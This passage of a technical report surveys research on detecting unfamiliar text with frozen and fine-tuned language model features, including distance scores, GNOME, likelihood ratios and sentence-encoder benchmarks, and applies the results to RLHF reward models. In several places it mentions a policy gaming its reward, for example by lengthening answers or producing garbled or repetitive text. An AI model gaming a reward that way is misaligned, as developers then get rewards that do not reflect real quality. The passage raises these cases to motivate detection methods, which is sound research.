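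Fine-tuning seems to have shrunk some of the useful directions without erasing them. Uppaal and colleagues included a fourth fine-tuned RoBERTa, trained with a contrastive loss from earlier work. On this model's features, nearest-neighbour distance let through 71.3% of film-review sentences, as in the earlier example, but Mahalanobis distance let through only 1.5%. The information must still have been there, in directions too small to affect nearest-neighbour distance much. With RTE as the outliers, though, Mahalanobis distance still let through 31.2%, so some distinctions had either disappeared or become too faint to use.

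The choice of layer also affects outlier detection. Using the vector that feeds the final classification weights, one step closer to the output, raised the cross-entropy model's FPR95 on RTE from 28.5% to 37.3%. In a reward model, $\phi$ is in the same position.

### New topics within one news site

To create a same-domain shift, Uppaal and colleagues split NewsCategory, a collection of HuffPost news items, into two sets of topics. They fine-tuned the model on one set and used the other, which included sports, food and travel, as the outliers. Here the order reversed. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.550 with frozen features and 0.877 with fine-tuned ones, and FPR95 fell from 93.9% to 46.7%. A detector that guesses has an FPR95 of 95%, so the frozen version was hardly doing anything. (Their main results list 0.877 for both the cross-entropy and the contrastive model, while their epoch-by-epoch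 results give 0.887 for cross-entropy, a difference too small to matter.)

The reversal is much smaller with nearest-neighbour distance, which had an AUROC of 0.816 with frozen features and 0.925 with fine-tuned ones. Frozen features clearly contain a good deal of information about a news item's topic, but Mahalanobis distance probably obscures it with the many directions unrelated to topic. A developer who must use frozen features and expects new content within a familiar kind of text would do better with nearest-neighbour distance than with Mahalanobis distance.

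### Domain clusters and class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by how the familiar texts cluster, measured by the angles between feature vectors. In the frozen model, the means of the 20 newsgroup classes were only about 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post lay about 4.3 degrees from its own class mean. The classes overlapped completely, so the whole dataset formed one tight cluster. Texts from another source formed a separate cluster, so distance easily distinguished the two.

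After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class means were about 90 degrees apart, and a typical post lay roughly 20 degrees from its own class mean. The single domain cluster had split into class clusters spread widely through the space. Fine-tuning trains the model to move every text towards one of these clusters, even texts that belong to none of them. A sentence from Wikipedia then tends to land between the clusters it most resembles, and sometimes close enough to one to be mistaken for familiar text.

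In the frozen model, new topics from the same news site lay inside the domain cluster, only 0.1 degrees farther from the nearest class mean than familiar items. The gap grew to about 13 degrees after one epoch of cross-entropy training and 22 degrees after ten, because fine-tuning pulled the familiar items towards their own class means more strongly than it pulled the new ones.

A wider average gap does not always mean better detection. With newsgroup posts and RTE, the gap widened slightly between the first and tenth epochs, from 26.6 to 29.7 degrees, yet detection got worse. FPR95 depends on the outliers nearest to a class cluster, and an average may not reflect those.

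### Early stopping

Uppaal and colleagues also measured outlier detection after every epoch. The results below are for cross-entropy training and Mahalanobis distance, with the classifier's accuracy on familiar texts in brackets.

| Familiar texts and outliers | FPR95, frozen | After 1 epoch | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, RTE sentences | 0.0% | 22.1% (79.1%) | 22.9% (84.0%) | 28.5% (85.8%) |
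| IMDB reviews, SST-2 sentences | 0.4% | 25.4% (93.8%) | 34.4% (93.7%) | 61.8% (93.9%) |
| NewsCategory, new topics | 93.9% | 62.6% (74.5%) | 54.7% (84.2%) | 47.9% (89.0%) |

They recommend early stopping, which means ending training before detection gets too much worse. This is clearly good advice for the film reviews, because the classifier was as accurate after one epoch as after ten, and the other nine epochs more than doubled the FPR95. Early stopping helps less with the newsgroup posts, because most of the damage to detection happened in the first epoch, and stopping there lowers accuracy by almost seven percentage points. On new topics, early stopping makes detection worse.

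The first epoch is the most relevant to reward models, which developers usually train for only a few passes. With 11,314 newsgroup posts in batches of four, it took about 2,800 steps, nearly as many as the pass over preference pairs in the earlier weight-decay estimate, and it used the same learning rate and weight decay. At those settings, weight decay would shrink a weight by about 0.03%, far too little to explain a rise in FPR95 from 0% to 22%. The gradients of the classification loss must have caused nearly all of that rise.

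### The same reversal on eight pairs

Chen and colleagues ran a more balanced comparison, with four domain-shift pairs, four same-domain pairs and five random seeds. Uppaal and colleagues mostly report single runs, although they repeated two pairs three times and found no significant change. In the table, "length" is the average number of tokens in the familiar texts and in the outliers. The last two columns give FPR95 (FAR95 in their paper) for Mahalanobis distance.

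| Familiar texts | Outliers | Length | Classes | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 review sentences | IMDB reviews | 19 / 230 | 2 | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 review sentences | 230 / 19 | 2 | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 17 / 68 | 2 | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 68 / 17 | 2 | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| NewsCategory | New topics | 30 / 29 | 5 | 90.1% | 58.2% |
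| AGNews (news) | New topics | 23 / 21 | 4 | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD (assistant requests) | Unsupported requests | 7 / 7 | 12 | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | Unsupported requests | 8 / 9 | 150 | 73.3% | 12.3% |

Averaged over the domain-shift pairs, FPR95 was 29.90% with frozen features and 80.95% with fine-tuned ones. Over the same-domain pairs, it was 70.68% with frozen features and 33.89% with fine-tuned ones. In each group, the features that did better on average also did better on every pair, and nearest-neighbour distance gave the same pattern.

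The average results for frozen features depend heavily on the two pairs with film reviews, where they detected almost all the outliers. In those pairs, the familiar texts and the outliers differ in length by a factor of 12. In the other two pairs, where the classifier was trained to spot toxic comments, the lengths differ by a factor of four, and frozen features missed 44% and 74% of the outliers. They still did better than fine-tuned features on these pairs, but not well enough to justify "near perfect", the phrase in the title of Uppaal and colleagues' paper.

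Length also confounds the comparison between the two kinds of shift, because all four domain-shift pairs differ greatly in length and none of the same-domain pairs do. No pair tested a change of source with length held constant. Some of the advantage of frozen features may therefore come from detecting length, which matters for RLHF because a policy can make its answers longer without making them worse.

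Li and colleagues call it "fundamentally flawed" to detect outliers with features trained to tell familiar classes apart, because separating those classes is a different task from detecting whether an input comes from another distribution. In the same-domain rows, however, fine-tuning on familiar classes halved the FPR95 for new ones, so their objection goes too far for pretrained text models. It fits the domain-shift rows much better.

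### Sentence length and word order

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning discards general properties of language that the class labels don't need. They tested this with two probes, small classifiers trained to predict one property from fixed features. One predicts the length of a sentence, and the other detects whether two neighbouring words in it are swapped. If a probe's accuracy falls after fine-tuning, the features have lost information about that property, or at least that information is harder to extract.

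They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify SST-2 sentences as positive or negative and ran both probes during training. As training went on, classification accuracy rose, while the accuracy of both probes and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. This fits their explanation, but many quantities drift in one direction during training, so the shared decline doesn't show that one drop caused the other. The length probe is more convincing because length is what separates SST-2 from IMDB.

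*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) gives related evidence from detectors of AI-written text. On text from AI models that were not in the training data, a linear classifier on frozen features scored 0.752 and a fully fine-tuned detector scored 0.831, where 0.5 is chance. The linear classifier therefore achieved about 76% of the fine-tuned detector's advantage over chance. In a comparison on the same data, fine-tuning did better on four of five model architectures. These classifiers were trained on labelled examples of human and AI-written text, so the results show that the frozen features contain the signal, but not that distance from the reference set would detect it.

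### Gentler fine-tuning

If fine-tuning hurts outlier detection by overwriting pretrained features, changing them less should help. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of limiting the change. They also tried a margin loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes those of different classes at least a set distance apart. The table gives the average FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance.

| Features | Domain shift | Same-domain shift | Average |
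|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% |
| Optimiser that pulls weights back towards their pretrained values | 78.4% | 33.1% | 55.8% |
| Learning rate 10 times higher for the head | 76.2% | 31.6% | 53.9% |
| Linear probing before fine-tuning | 60.3% | 41.6% | 50.9% |
| Margin loss | 51.7% | 37.6% | 44.6% |

Linear probing trains only the head and keeps the rest of the model frozen. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning the whole model closed about 40% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and frozen features under domain shift, but lowered performance by almost eight percentage points under same-domain shift.

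The two-weight network from the theory section shows why this helps. Suppose the feature now helps to predict the target, so the correct product $ab$ is 1 instead of 0. From the same starting point as before, ordinary training moves both weights, and the body weight $a$ ends at about 1.27. If the developer first trains the head weight $b$ alone, it reaches 1 and the error falls to zero, so training both weights afterwards leaves $a$ unchanged.

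In a real model, training the head alone can't remove all the error. Uppaal and colleagues found that a classifier with a frozen body reached only about 61% accuracy on newsgroup posts after 100 epochs, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 86% in ten. Once the body is trained too, the remaining error moves it away from its pretrained state. That is probably why linear probing first recovers only part of the loss, and it suggests that any gentle method is limited because it has to change the features to improve accuracy.

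The margin loss did better on average than all three gentler methods, though its gains varied by dataset. It cut FPR95 from 47.8% to 4.7% when the familiar texts were IMDB reviews, but left it at about 97% when they were Wikipedia comments.

### Combining the two scores

Since neither set of features wins everywhere, Chen and colleagues used both. Their score, GNOME, takes four steps:

1. Compute the text's squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean in the frozen model, $D_{\text{pre}}$.
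2. Do the same in the fine-tuned model, which gives $D_{\text{ft}}$.
3. Standardise each distance with its mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ over familiar texts held out from training.
4. Average the two results.

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{D_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Standardising matters because the two distances can have very different spreads. Suppose both average 800 on familiar texts, with a standard deviation of 50 in the frozen model and 200 in the fine-tuned one. A text from a new domain scores 1,100 in the frozen model and 850 in the fine-tuned one, while a text from a new class scores 825 and 1,600. If the two distances vary independently, with a plain average the first text is 1.7 standard deviations above the familiar mean and the second is 4.0, because its larger spread gives the fine-tuned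 distance more influence. With GNOME, which standardises the distances first, the figures are 4.4 and 3.2. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect. Leaving out the standardisation raised FPR95 from 36.9% to 44.0% under domain shift and lowered it from 36.1% to 33.3% under same-domain shift.

Over all eight pairs, GNOME had an average FPR95 of 36.5%, 8.1 percentage points better than the margin loss, the best earlier method. Running two models does not by itself explain the gain, since averaging the scores of two separately fine-tuned RoBERTas gave 56.1%, and five gave 55.4%. Chen and colleagues also tried joining or averaging the two feature vectors before computing a distance, but this raised FPR95 under same-domain shift by about 20 percentage points. On outliers from entirely different tasks, where both the source and the content change, GNOME's FPR95 was 13.0%, against 17.9% for the frozen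 features alone.

If only one of the two distances reacts to an outlier, by $t$ standard deviations, and the other adds independent noise, their average reacts by only $t/\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations. GNOME is therefore a little worse than frozen features under domain shift (36.9% against 29.9%) and than fine-tuned features under same-domain shift (36.1% against 33.9%). A developer who knew which shift to expect could weight the two distances to suit it, but tuning the weights requires examples of the outliers.

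Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, avoid this dilution by using the two feature spaces one after the other. They found the same reversal in image classifiers trained on narrow collections such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. Nearest-neighbour distance in a frozen image model missed 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images from new classes in the same domain. After fine-tuning, the figures were 25.4% and 61.9%.

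The method first rejects any image that lies farther out in the frozen model's feature space than 99% of the training images, then scores the rest with the fine-tuned features. FPR95 was 3.2% for images from other domains and 65.2% for images from new classes, so the filter kept most of the strength of both feature sets.

A filter like this works best when the familiar data are narrow. In a collection of rock photographs, a few odd training images, including one of a marble countertop, loosened the cut-off so much that 52.5% of the outliers passed. Setting the cut-off to accept 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced this to 27.9%. Preference data that mix recipes, code and legal advice may well have the same problem. A filter also only accepts or rejects an input, while the penalty $\gamma D$ in reinforcement learning needs a score that rises gradually, which GNOME provides.

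### From class labels to preference labels

The models in both text studies are small by current standards. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on BERT, an older model of similar size, and on RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights. In both, frozen features again did better under domain shift and fine-tuned features did better under same-domain shift. Fine-tuned features performed almost the same in all three models, with an average FPR95 between 81% and 85% under domain shift and between 33% and 35% under same-domain shift. Frozen features varied far more. Their FPR95 under domain shift was 29.9% for the standard RoBERTa, 58.7% for RoBERTa-large and 60.6% for BERT, so a developer can't assume that every frozen model will work well or that a larger one will work better.

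Results also depend on how the developer extracts features from the frozen model. Both groups used the vector at the first token of each text. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged over all tokens in the first and last layers, the frozen model's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% under same-domain shift but rose by about six percentage points under domain shift. Part of the weakness of frozen features on new classes therefore comes from the choice of vector, not from pretraining.

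These results may not carry over to reward models, because class labels may be a poor stand-in for preferences. Chen and colleagues' domain-shift pairs all involve two classes, while their same-domain pairs involve between 4 and 150. Fine-tuned features did much better on new classes when the training labels had 12 or 150 classes than when they had four or five. Uppaal and colleagues' cross-entropy model also had a far lower FPR95 under domain shift when it had learned 20 newsgroup topics (8.7% to 28.5%) than when it had learned two kinds of film review (61.8%). Perhaps fine-tuning preserves more information when the labels require more distinctions. If so, it would preserve relatively little in a reward model, which learns from two-way choices and outputs a single number.

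There is some evidence that training on fewer classes does not make outliers harder to detect. Podolskiy and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same assistant requests twice, once with 12 intents and once with the intents merged into three, and the AUROC was 0.998 both times. The outliers in that dataset are easy to detect, so there was little room for a difference to show. But the datasets in the other comparisons differ in so many ways that the number of classes may not explain their different results. Preference judgements may also depend on accuracy, tone and completeness at once, which could lead a reward model to keep many distinctions even though it outputs one number.

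A classifier always mislabels a text from a new class, because the correct label is not among its options. Under domain shift, it can still be right. For example, a model trained on long film reviews may correctly label a short one as positive, although Chen and colleagues note that accuracy tends to drop. So fine-tuned features did better where every outlier is an error, and frozen features did better where the classifier may label many outliers correctly. Reward models have no direct equivalent of a new class, since every response can in principle get an accurate score.

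## Experiments with larger language models and general sentence encoders

Developers build reward models on decoder language models with billions of weights, so results from RoBERTa are only a starting point. Experiments with larger models confirm that frozen features detect a domain shift almost perfectly and that fine-tuning helps to detect new classes within the same kind of text. Whether fine-tuning also damages detection under domain shift depends on the training loss. The damage disappears when the model learns to write the class name as text, but it seems to return when developers replace the output layer with a classifier, which is close to how they build a reward model.

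Results for general sentence encoders vary more. How well they detect outliers depends heavily on their training, and distances in their embedding space reflect topic far better than correctness.

### LLaMA before and after fine-tuning

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested four of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion weights, as frozen models and also fine-tuned the smallest. They used the vector at the last token of each text, just before the output layer, which is where a reward model usually computes $\phi$.

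For domain shift, the familiar texts were SST-2 review sentences or newsgroup posts, and the outliers came from other sources. For same-domain shift, half of the intents in CLINC150's banking requests were familiar and the other half were outliers. The travel requests were split the same way. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Model | SST-2 against other sources | New banking intents | New travel intents |
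|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frozen | 0.991 (0%) | 0.896 (56.8%) | 0.895 (68.0%) |
| 13B, frozen | 0.992 (0%) | 0.905 (40.8%) | 0.942 (48.5%) |
| 30B, frozen | 0.994 (0.3%) | 0.895 (47.2%) | 0.926 (45.8%) |
| 65B, frozen | 0.991 (0.7%) | 0.951 (25.5%) | 0.959 (18.2%) |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.993 (0.4%) | 0.958 (23.1%) | 0.980 (4.5%) |

Fine-tuning the 7B model greatly improved detection of new intents, as it did with RoBERTa, and did not noticeably hurt detection under domain shift. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text, the AUROC was 0.997 before fine-tuning and 0.995 after.

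The domain-shift tests are easy, however. Liu and colleagues left out IMDB reviews when SST-2 was the familiar text, because both collections are about sentiment. Fine-tuned RoBERTa missed 91% of the outliers on that pair in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so it was the test most likely to reveal damage from fine-tuning.

Frozen features also generally got better at detecting new intents as the models grew, though the 30B model had a lower AUROC than the 13B model on both sets of requests. The frozen 65B model did about as well on banking requests as the fine-tuned 7B model. A developer who already runs a very large frozen model may therefore gain less from fine-tuned features than the RoBERTa results suggest.

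### How the training loss affects the features

Liu and colleagues used generative fine-tuning, in which the model reads a text and learns to write its label, such as "positive", as the next words. They also used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable correction to some weight matrices. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, their version trains about 131,000 new numbers alongside 16.8 million frozen ones. Both generative fine-tuning and LoRA could protect the pretrained features.

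In a comparison that better isolates the effect of the loss, Liu and colleagues replaced the output layer with a classifier, trained the model on SST-2, and compared it with generative fine-tuning on the same data. Generative fine-tuning gave better outlier detection with every score they tried, especially the distance-based ones. They conclude that classification training harms distance scores in large models as it does in small ones. They show this only as training curves for one dataset, so it is hard to say how large the harm is.

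A plausible reason is that generative fine-tuning reuses the pretrained output layer. The model can already produce the word "positive", so training only has to teach it when to do so. A new classifier starts with random weights, so training probably moves the body of the network further from its pretrained state, as in the two-weight example.

A reward model also gets a new output layer, with one output instead of one per class. The curves for classification training are therefore better evidence about reward models than the last row of the table. A developer who wants a generative loss could train a model to write its verdict on a response as text, but that model would not have the simple reward head described at the start.

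### Cosine distance and small reference sets

Liu and colleagues recommend cosine distance over Mahalanobis distance. Cosine distance measures the angle between a text's features and those of the closest reference text, so it ranks texts in the same order as nearest-neighbour distance with $k=1$. With full reference sets, the two performed about equally well. With a single reference text per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5, because one text per class gives no information about how the features vary. Cosine distance still reached 0.991 on newsgroup posts and 0.905 on banking requests.

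Liu and colleagues attribute the strong performance of cosine distance to the spread of the feature vectors. On CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between two texts was 0.9991 for RoBERTa-large and 0.473 for LLaMA-7B, or angles of about 2 and 62 degrees. RoBERTa's vectors all point in nearly the same direction, so the angles between them carry little information. They call the LLaMA vectors isotropic, meaning evenly spread in all directions, but isotropic vectors would have an average similarity near 0, so "less crowded" is more accurate.

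Mahalanobis distance is less affected by crowding because it first subtracts the mean. With SST-2 as the familiar text, frozen RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 0.971 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.919 with cosine distance. For LLaMA-7B, the AUROCs were 0.991 and 0.990. So whether to prefer one distance over the other depends on the encoder.

Storing the frozen 7B model's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 barely changed the AUROC, but storing them in 8 bits lowered it from 0.991 to 0.955. A developer who compresses a second, frozen model to save memory should re-measure the outlier score's AUROC after doing so.

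### The likelihood ratio of a base model and its fine-tuned version

Language models also assign a probability to every text, which allows an outlier score that uses no features at all. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probabilities from a pretrained model and a fine-tuned copy. Like GNOME, the score draws on both versions of the model. It takes four steps:

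1. Take a pretrained model, which gives a text $x$ the probability $p_\theta(x)$.
2. Fine-tune a copy on the familiar texts, without labels. The copy gives the probability $p_{\theta'}(x)$.
3. For a new text, multiply the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, once in each model.
4. Divide the two results.

$$S(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}, \qquad \log S(x) = \sum_{t}\Big[\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta'}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

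A high ratio marks an outlier. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if a developer knew the true distributions of outliers and familiar texts, flagging texts with a high ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ would catch the most outliers at any given rate of false alarms. The distribution of outliers is unknown, so the method uses the pretrained model's distribution instead, assuming that outliers are ordinary language of some kind.

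The fine-tuned model's probability alone is a poor outlier score because short texts get higher probabilities. Suppose a familiar text has 100 tokens, with an average log-probability of $-3$ per token in the pretrained model and $-2.5$ in the fine-tuned one. An outlier has 20 tokens, with averages of $-3$ and $-3.2$. The fine-tuned model's total log-probability is $-250$ for the familiar text and $-64$ for the outlier, so the outlier looks far more familiar. The log of the ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned probability is $-50$ for the familiar text and $+4$ for the outlier, so the outlier correctly gets the higher score.

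Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found the same thing with Llama 2 7B, using newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and film-review sentences as the outliers. The AUROC was 0.008 for the fine-tuned model's probability alone and 1.000 for the ratio.

Under same-domain shift, the ratio did well when the familiar texts had few classes. Its AUROC was 0.994 on the ROSTD assistant requests and 0.993 on SNIPS, a similar collection with five familiar intents. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, it reached 0.917 with the 7B version of Llama 2 and 0.915 with the 13B version, while Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis score on a fine-tuned classifier reached 0.982. That classifier is far smaller but learned from the intent labels, which helped more here than billions of extra weights.

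The ratio also fails when outliers don't resemble ordinary language. On SMS spam, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, while the fine-tuned model's probability alone had 0.960. Spammers misspell words on purpose, which makes their messages improbable under both models. A policy that earns reward with garbled or repetitive text could cause the same problem.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had fine-tuned models answer questions from outside their field and computed the ratio for the question, the answer, both together, and the answer given the question. They recommend the answer alone, but in their main results it did best on only three of the six pairs, all with a model for legal text. For a mathematics model, the answer given the question did best. With general reading questions from SQuAD 2.0 as the outliers, that version had an AUROC of 0.739 for the mathematics model and only 0.392 for the legal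 one. A developer would need examples of the outliers to know which version to use.

A reward model can't compute this ratio itself, because it has no output layer for words. But RLHF already uses something very similar. Treat the policy $\pi$ as the source of outliers and the SFT model as the source of familiar text. The log of the ratio for a response is then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x),$$

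and its average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence that developers already subtract from the reward. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no outlier score can be better than this ratio at telling the policy's responses to a prompt from the SFT model's. A distance in feature space can only improve on the KL penalty by doing something else, such as tracking reward errors more closely or ignoring harmless changes in wording.

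### Benchmarks of frozen sentence encoders

Two benchmarks compare many frozen encoders and many outlier scores. They are the best available evidence on how much the choice of encoder matters, although neither includes Mahalanobis distance.

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) combined 33 ways of computing a text's vector with 10 outlier scores and tested the combinations on 12 datasets. In each dataset, one or more classes of a labelled collection count as familiar and other classes count as outliers, so most of these tests involve same-domain shifts.

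The encoders include three decoder models, each in three versions. The first version learned to predict hidden words. The second also had contrastive training without labels, which teaches a model to give similar vectors to two slightly perturbed readings of the same text. The third had contrastive training on labelled pairs of related texts. The following figures are Xiao and Fan's AUROCs for the final-token vector, averaged over all datasets and scores.

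| Decoder model | Hidden-word prediction | Contrastive, no labels | Contrastive, labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.607 | 0.798 | 0.808 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.756 | 0.683 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.793 |

The three models started up to 15 percentage points apart but were almost equally good after training on labelled pairs, so this last stage of training mattered more than the choice of base model. These encoders count as frozen because nobody trained them on the benchmark's familiar texts, but frozen models can behave very differently from one another.

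No encoder performed best on every dataset. For example, when the outliers were newsgroup posts offering things for sale, Mistral's AUROC was 0.720 after training to predict hidden words and 0.531 after training on labelled pairs. The way token vectors were turned into a text embedding also affected performance. With the labelled-pair version of LLaMA-2, using the final token instead of the average over all tokens raised the AUROC on SMS spam from 0.789 to 0.914.

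The choice of outlier score had a similar effect. Averaged over all encoders and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.631 for a method that examines each feature separately to 0.789 for a small neural network that learns to reconstruct familiar vectors. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.777 over all encoders and 0.907 with the best encoder for each dataset. The 0.907 is optimistic, because choosing the best encoder requires knowing the results, but the 13-point gap shows how much a poor encoder can reduce AUROC.

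### Topic, sentiment and misinformation

Results in *Text-ADBench* depend strongly on how the outliers differ from the familiar texts. On Wikipedia entries sorted by subject, the best encoders had average AUROCs above 0.9. On film reviews, where positive reviews were the familiar texts and negative ones were the outliers, average AUROCs ranged from 0.437 to 0.565, close to guessing.

The models can recognise a negative review, even though it doesn't lie far from positive ones in their feature space. Xiao and Fan also gave an instruction-tuned Mistral model 100 familiar examples in a prompt and asked it to rate how abnormal each new text was. Its AUROC was 0.731 on the film reviews and 0.821 on single review sentences, while distance-based and reconstruction-based scores on Mistral's vectors stayed below 0.56 on the same samples. The prompt did much worse on most other datasets and averaged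 0.559 overall, against 0.811 for the best embedding method.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide in *TAD-Bench*, which tested eight encoders with eight outlier scores. Spam emails were easy to detect, and COVID-19 misinformation was fairly easy, with an AUROC of up to 0.954. On LIAR2, a collection of true and false statements, the AUROC varied widely and peaked at 0.792. The researchers suggest that the COVID-19 misinformation differs from true reports in style, while detecting the false statements in LIAR2 may require outside knowledge. For hate speech and offensive language, the AUROC rarely exceeded 0.6.

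In *TAD-Bench*, nearest-neighbour distance with OpenAI's largest embedding model had an AUROC of 0.17 on SMS spam, so it usually ranked ordinary messages as stranger than spam. Cao and colleagues left the outliers in the reference set and report that spam forms compact clusters, so the nearest neighbours of a spam message are probably other spam messages. A developer who adds the policy's responses to the reference set risks the same failure, because a trick that the policy repeats often enough will have close neighbours there and get a low outlier score.

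### Why sentence encoders separate topic better than correctness

Contrastive training explains much of this. For a text with vector $z$, a related text with vector $z^+$, and the vectors $z_j$ of unrelated texts in the same batch, a common loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z_j)/\tau}},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a small constant. Suppose $\tau = 0.05$, the similarity to the related text is 0.8, and the similarity to each of 63 unrelated texts is 0.3. The loss is about 0.003, so training has almost nothing left to correct. Now add a near-copy of the first text that contains a serious mistake, with a similarity of 0.78. The loss jumps to about 0.51, and training would push the two apart. In a batch of random texts, such near-copies are rare, so the encoder learns to separate topics and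 has little reason to separate correct statements from incorrect ones.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tests whether sentence encoders separate changes in fact from changes in style. Each example consists of a text, a rewrite that keeps the facts but changes the style, and a near-copy with one altered fact. On 8,327 test examples, an encoder with 80 million weights placed the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. Adeola then trained the encoder on similar examples to place the rewrite closer. After training, the rewrite was closer on average, but the altered copy was still closer in about 71% of cases. The test is deliberately hard, because the altered copy shares nearly all its words with the original. The examples were also written by a language model. Still, the results suggest that a sentence encoder would give "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg"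 nearly the same outlier score.

Encoders get mixed results on negation, where one word can reverse a statement's meaning. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) reports that encoders for assistant requests place a request that rejects an intent closer to that intent than a request that implies it. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), FastText, an older encoder, placed negated sentences closer to the originals than slightly corrupted ones, while a newer encoder did the reverse. The test also became less sensitive as sentences got longer, which is discouraging for responses several paragraphs long. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which RoBERTa and BERT still handled negation poorly after extra training on it.

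By contrast, *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that a text-only sentence encoder separated captions such as "a dog" and "not a dog" along a clear negation direction. The two findings are compatible because an encoder can have such a direction and still place a sentence and its negation close together, if the direction contributes little to the total distance. Mahalanobis distance could amplify the direction only if the reference texts vary little along it, but ordinary responses contain many negations.

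A preference pair is more like Adeola's examples than a random batch is, because its two responses often cover the same topic in similar words. Preference training therefore directly trains a reward model to separate good responses from similar bad ones, at least where the labels reflect the difference. None of these encoder studies measured distances between better and worse responses to the same prompt, so the claim that sentence encoders are weak on response quality is an inference from their results on facts, sentiment and negation.

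## Studies of prediction error: whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

The experiments so far measure how well a detector identifies a text's source. A detector that does this well is also good at catching wrong rewards only if the reward model makes far more errors on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. Methods from research on selective prediction can test whether it does.

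### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system gives an answer only when a score suggests that the answer is likely to be right, and otherwise withholds it. Suppose response $i$ has error score $s_i$, and $e_i$ is 1 if the model's output for it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a threshold $\tau$, the coverage is the share of responses kept, and the risk is the error rate among them:

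$$C(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}}.$$

The risk-coverage curve plots $R$ against $C$ as the threshold moves. If the score is useful, the error rate falls as the system rejects more inputs. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

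If a reward model scores 1,000 responses, 200 of them from a new domain, and misjudges 10% of the familiar responses and 12% of the new ones, it makes 80 + 24 = 104 errors, a rate of 10.4%. A perfect novelty detector rejects exactly the 200 new responses, which leaves 80 errors in 800, or 10.0%. If the error rate on new responses is 40% instead, the model makes 160 errors, and the same detector lowers the rate from 16% to 10%.

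| Score used to reject 200 responses | Error rate (AURC) if 12% of new responses are misjudged | Error rate (AURC) if 40% are |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 10.4% (0.104) | 16.0% (0.160) |
| Perfect novelty detector | 10.0% (0.100) | 10.0% (0.106) |
| Perfect error detector | 0% (0.006) | 0% (0.014) |

The novelty detector has an AUROC of 1.0 at spotting the new domain in both cases, but its AUROC at spotting errors is 0.52 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. Below 80% coverage, the new responses are gone and the detector has no way to choose among the familiar ones, so the error rate stays at 10% however many more the developer rejects.

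### Outlier labels and error labels

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most papers on outlier detection state the aim of catching a classifier's mistakes but test something else. Their example is a classifier that sorts apes from bears and receives a photograph of an ape from a breed missing from its training data. The usual test rewards a detector for flagging the photograph even if the classifier correctly answers "ape", and for not flagging a familiar kind of bear that the classifier calls an ape.

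They compared a range of scores on six image collections using AURC. The table shows their AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-100. Softmax confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its chosen class.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New kinds of object within known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
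| Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 456 | 470 |

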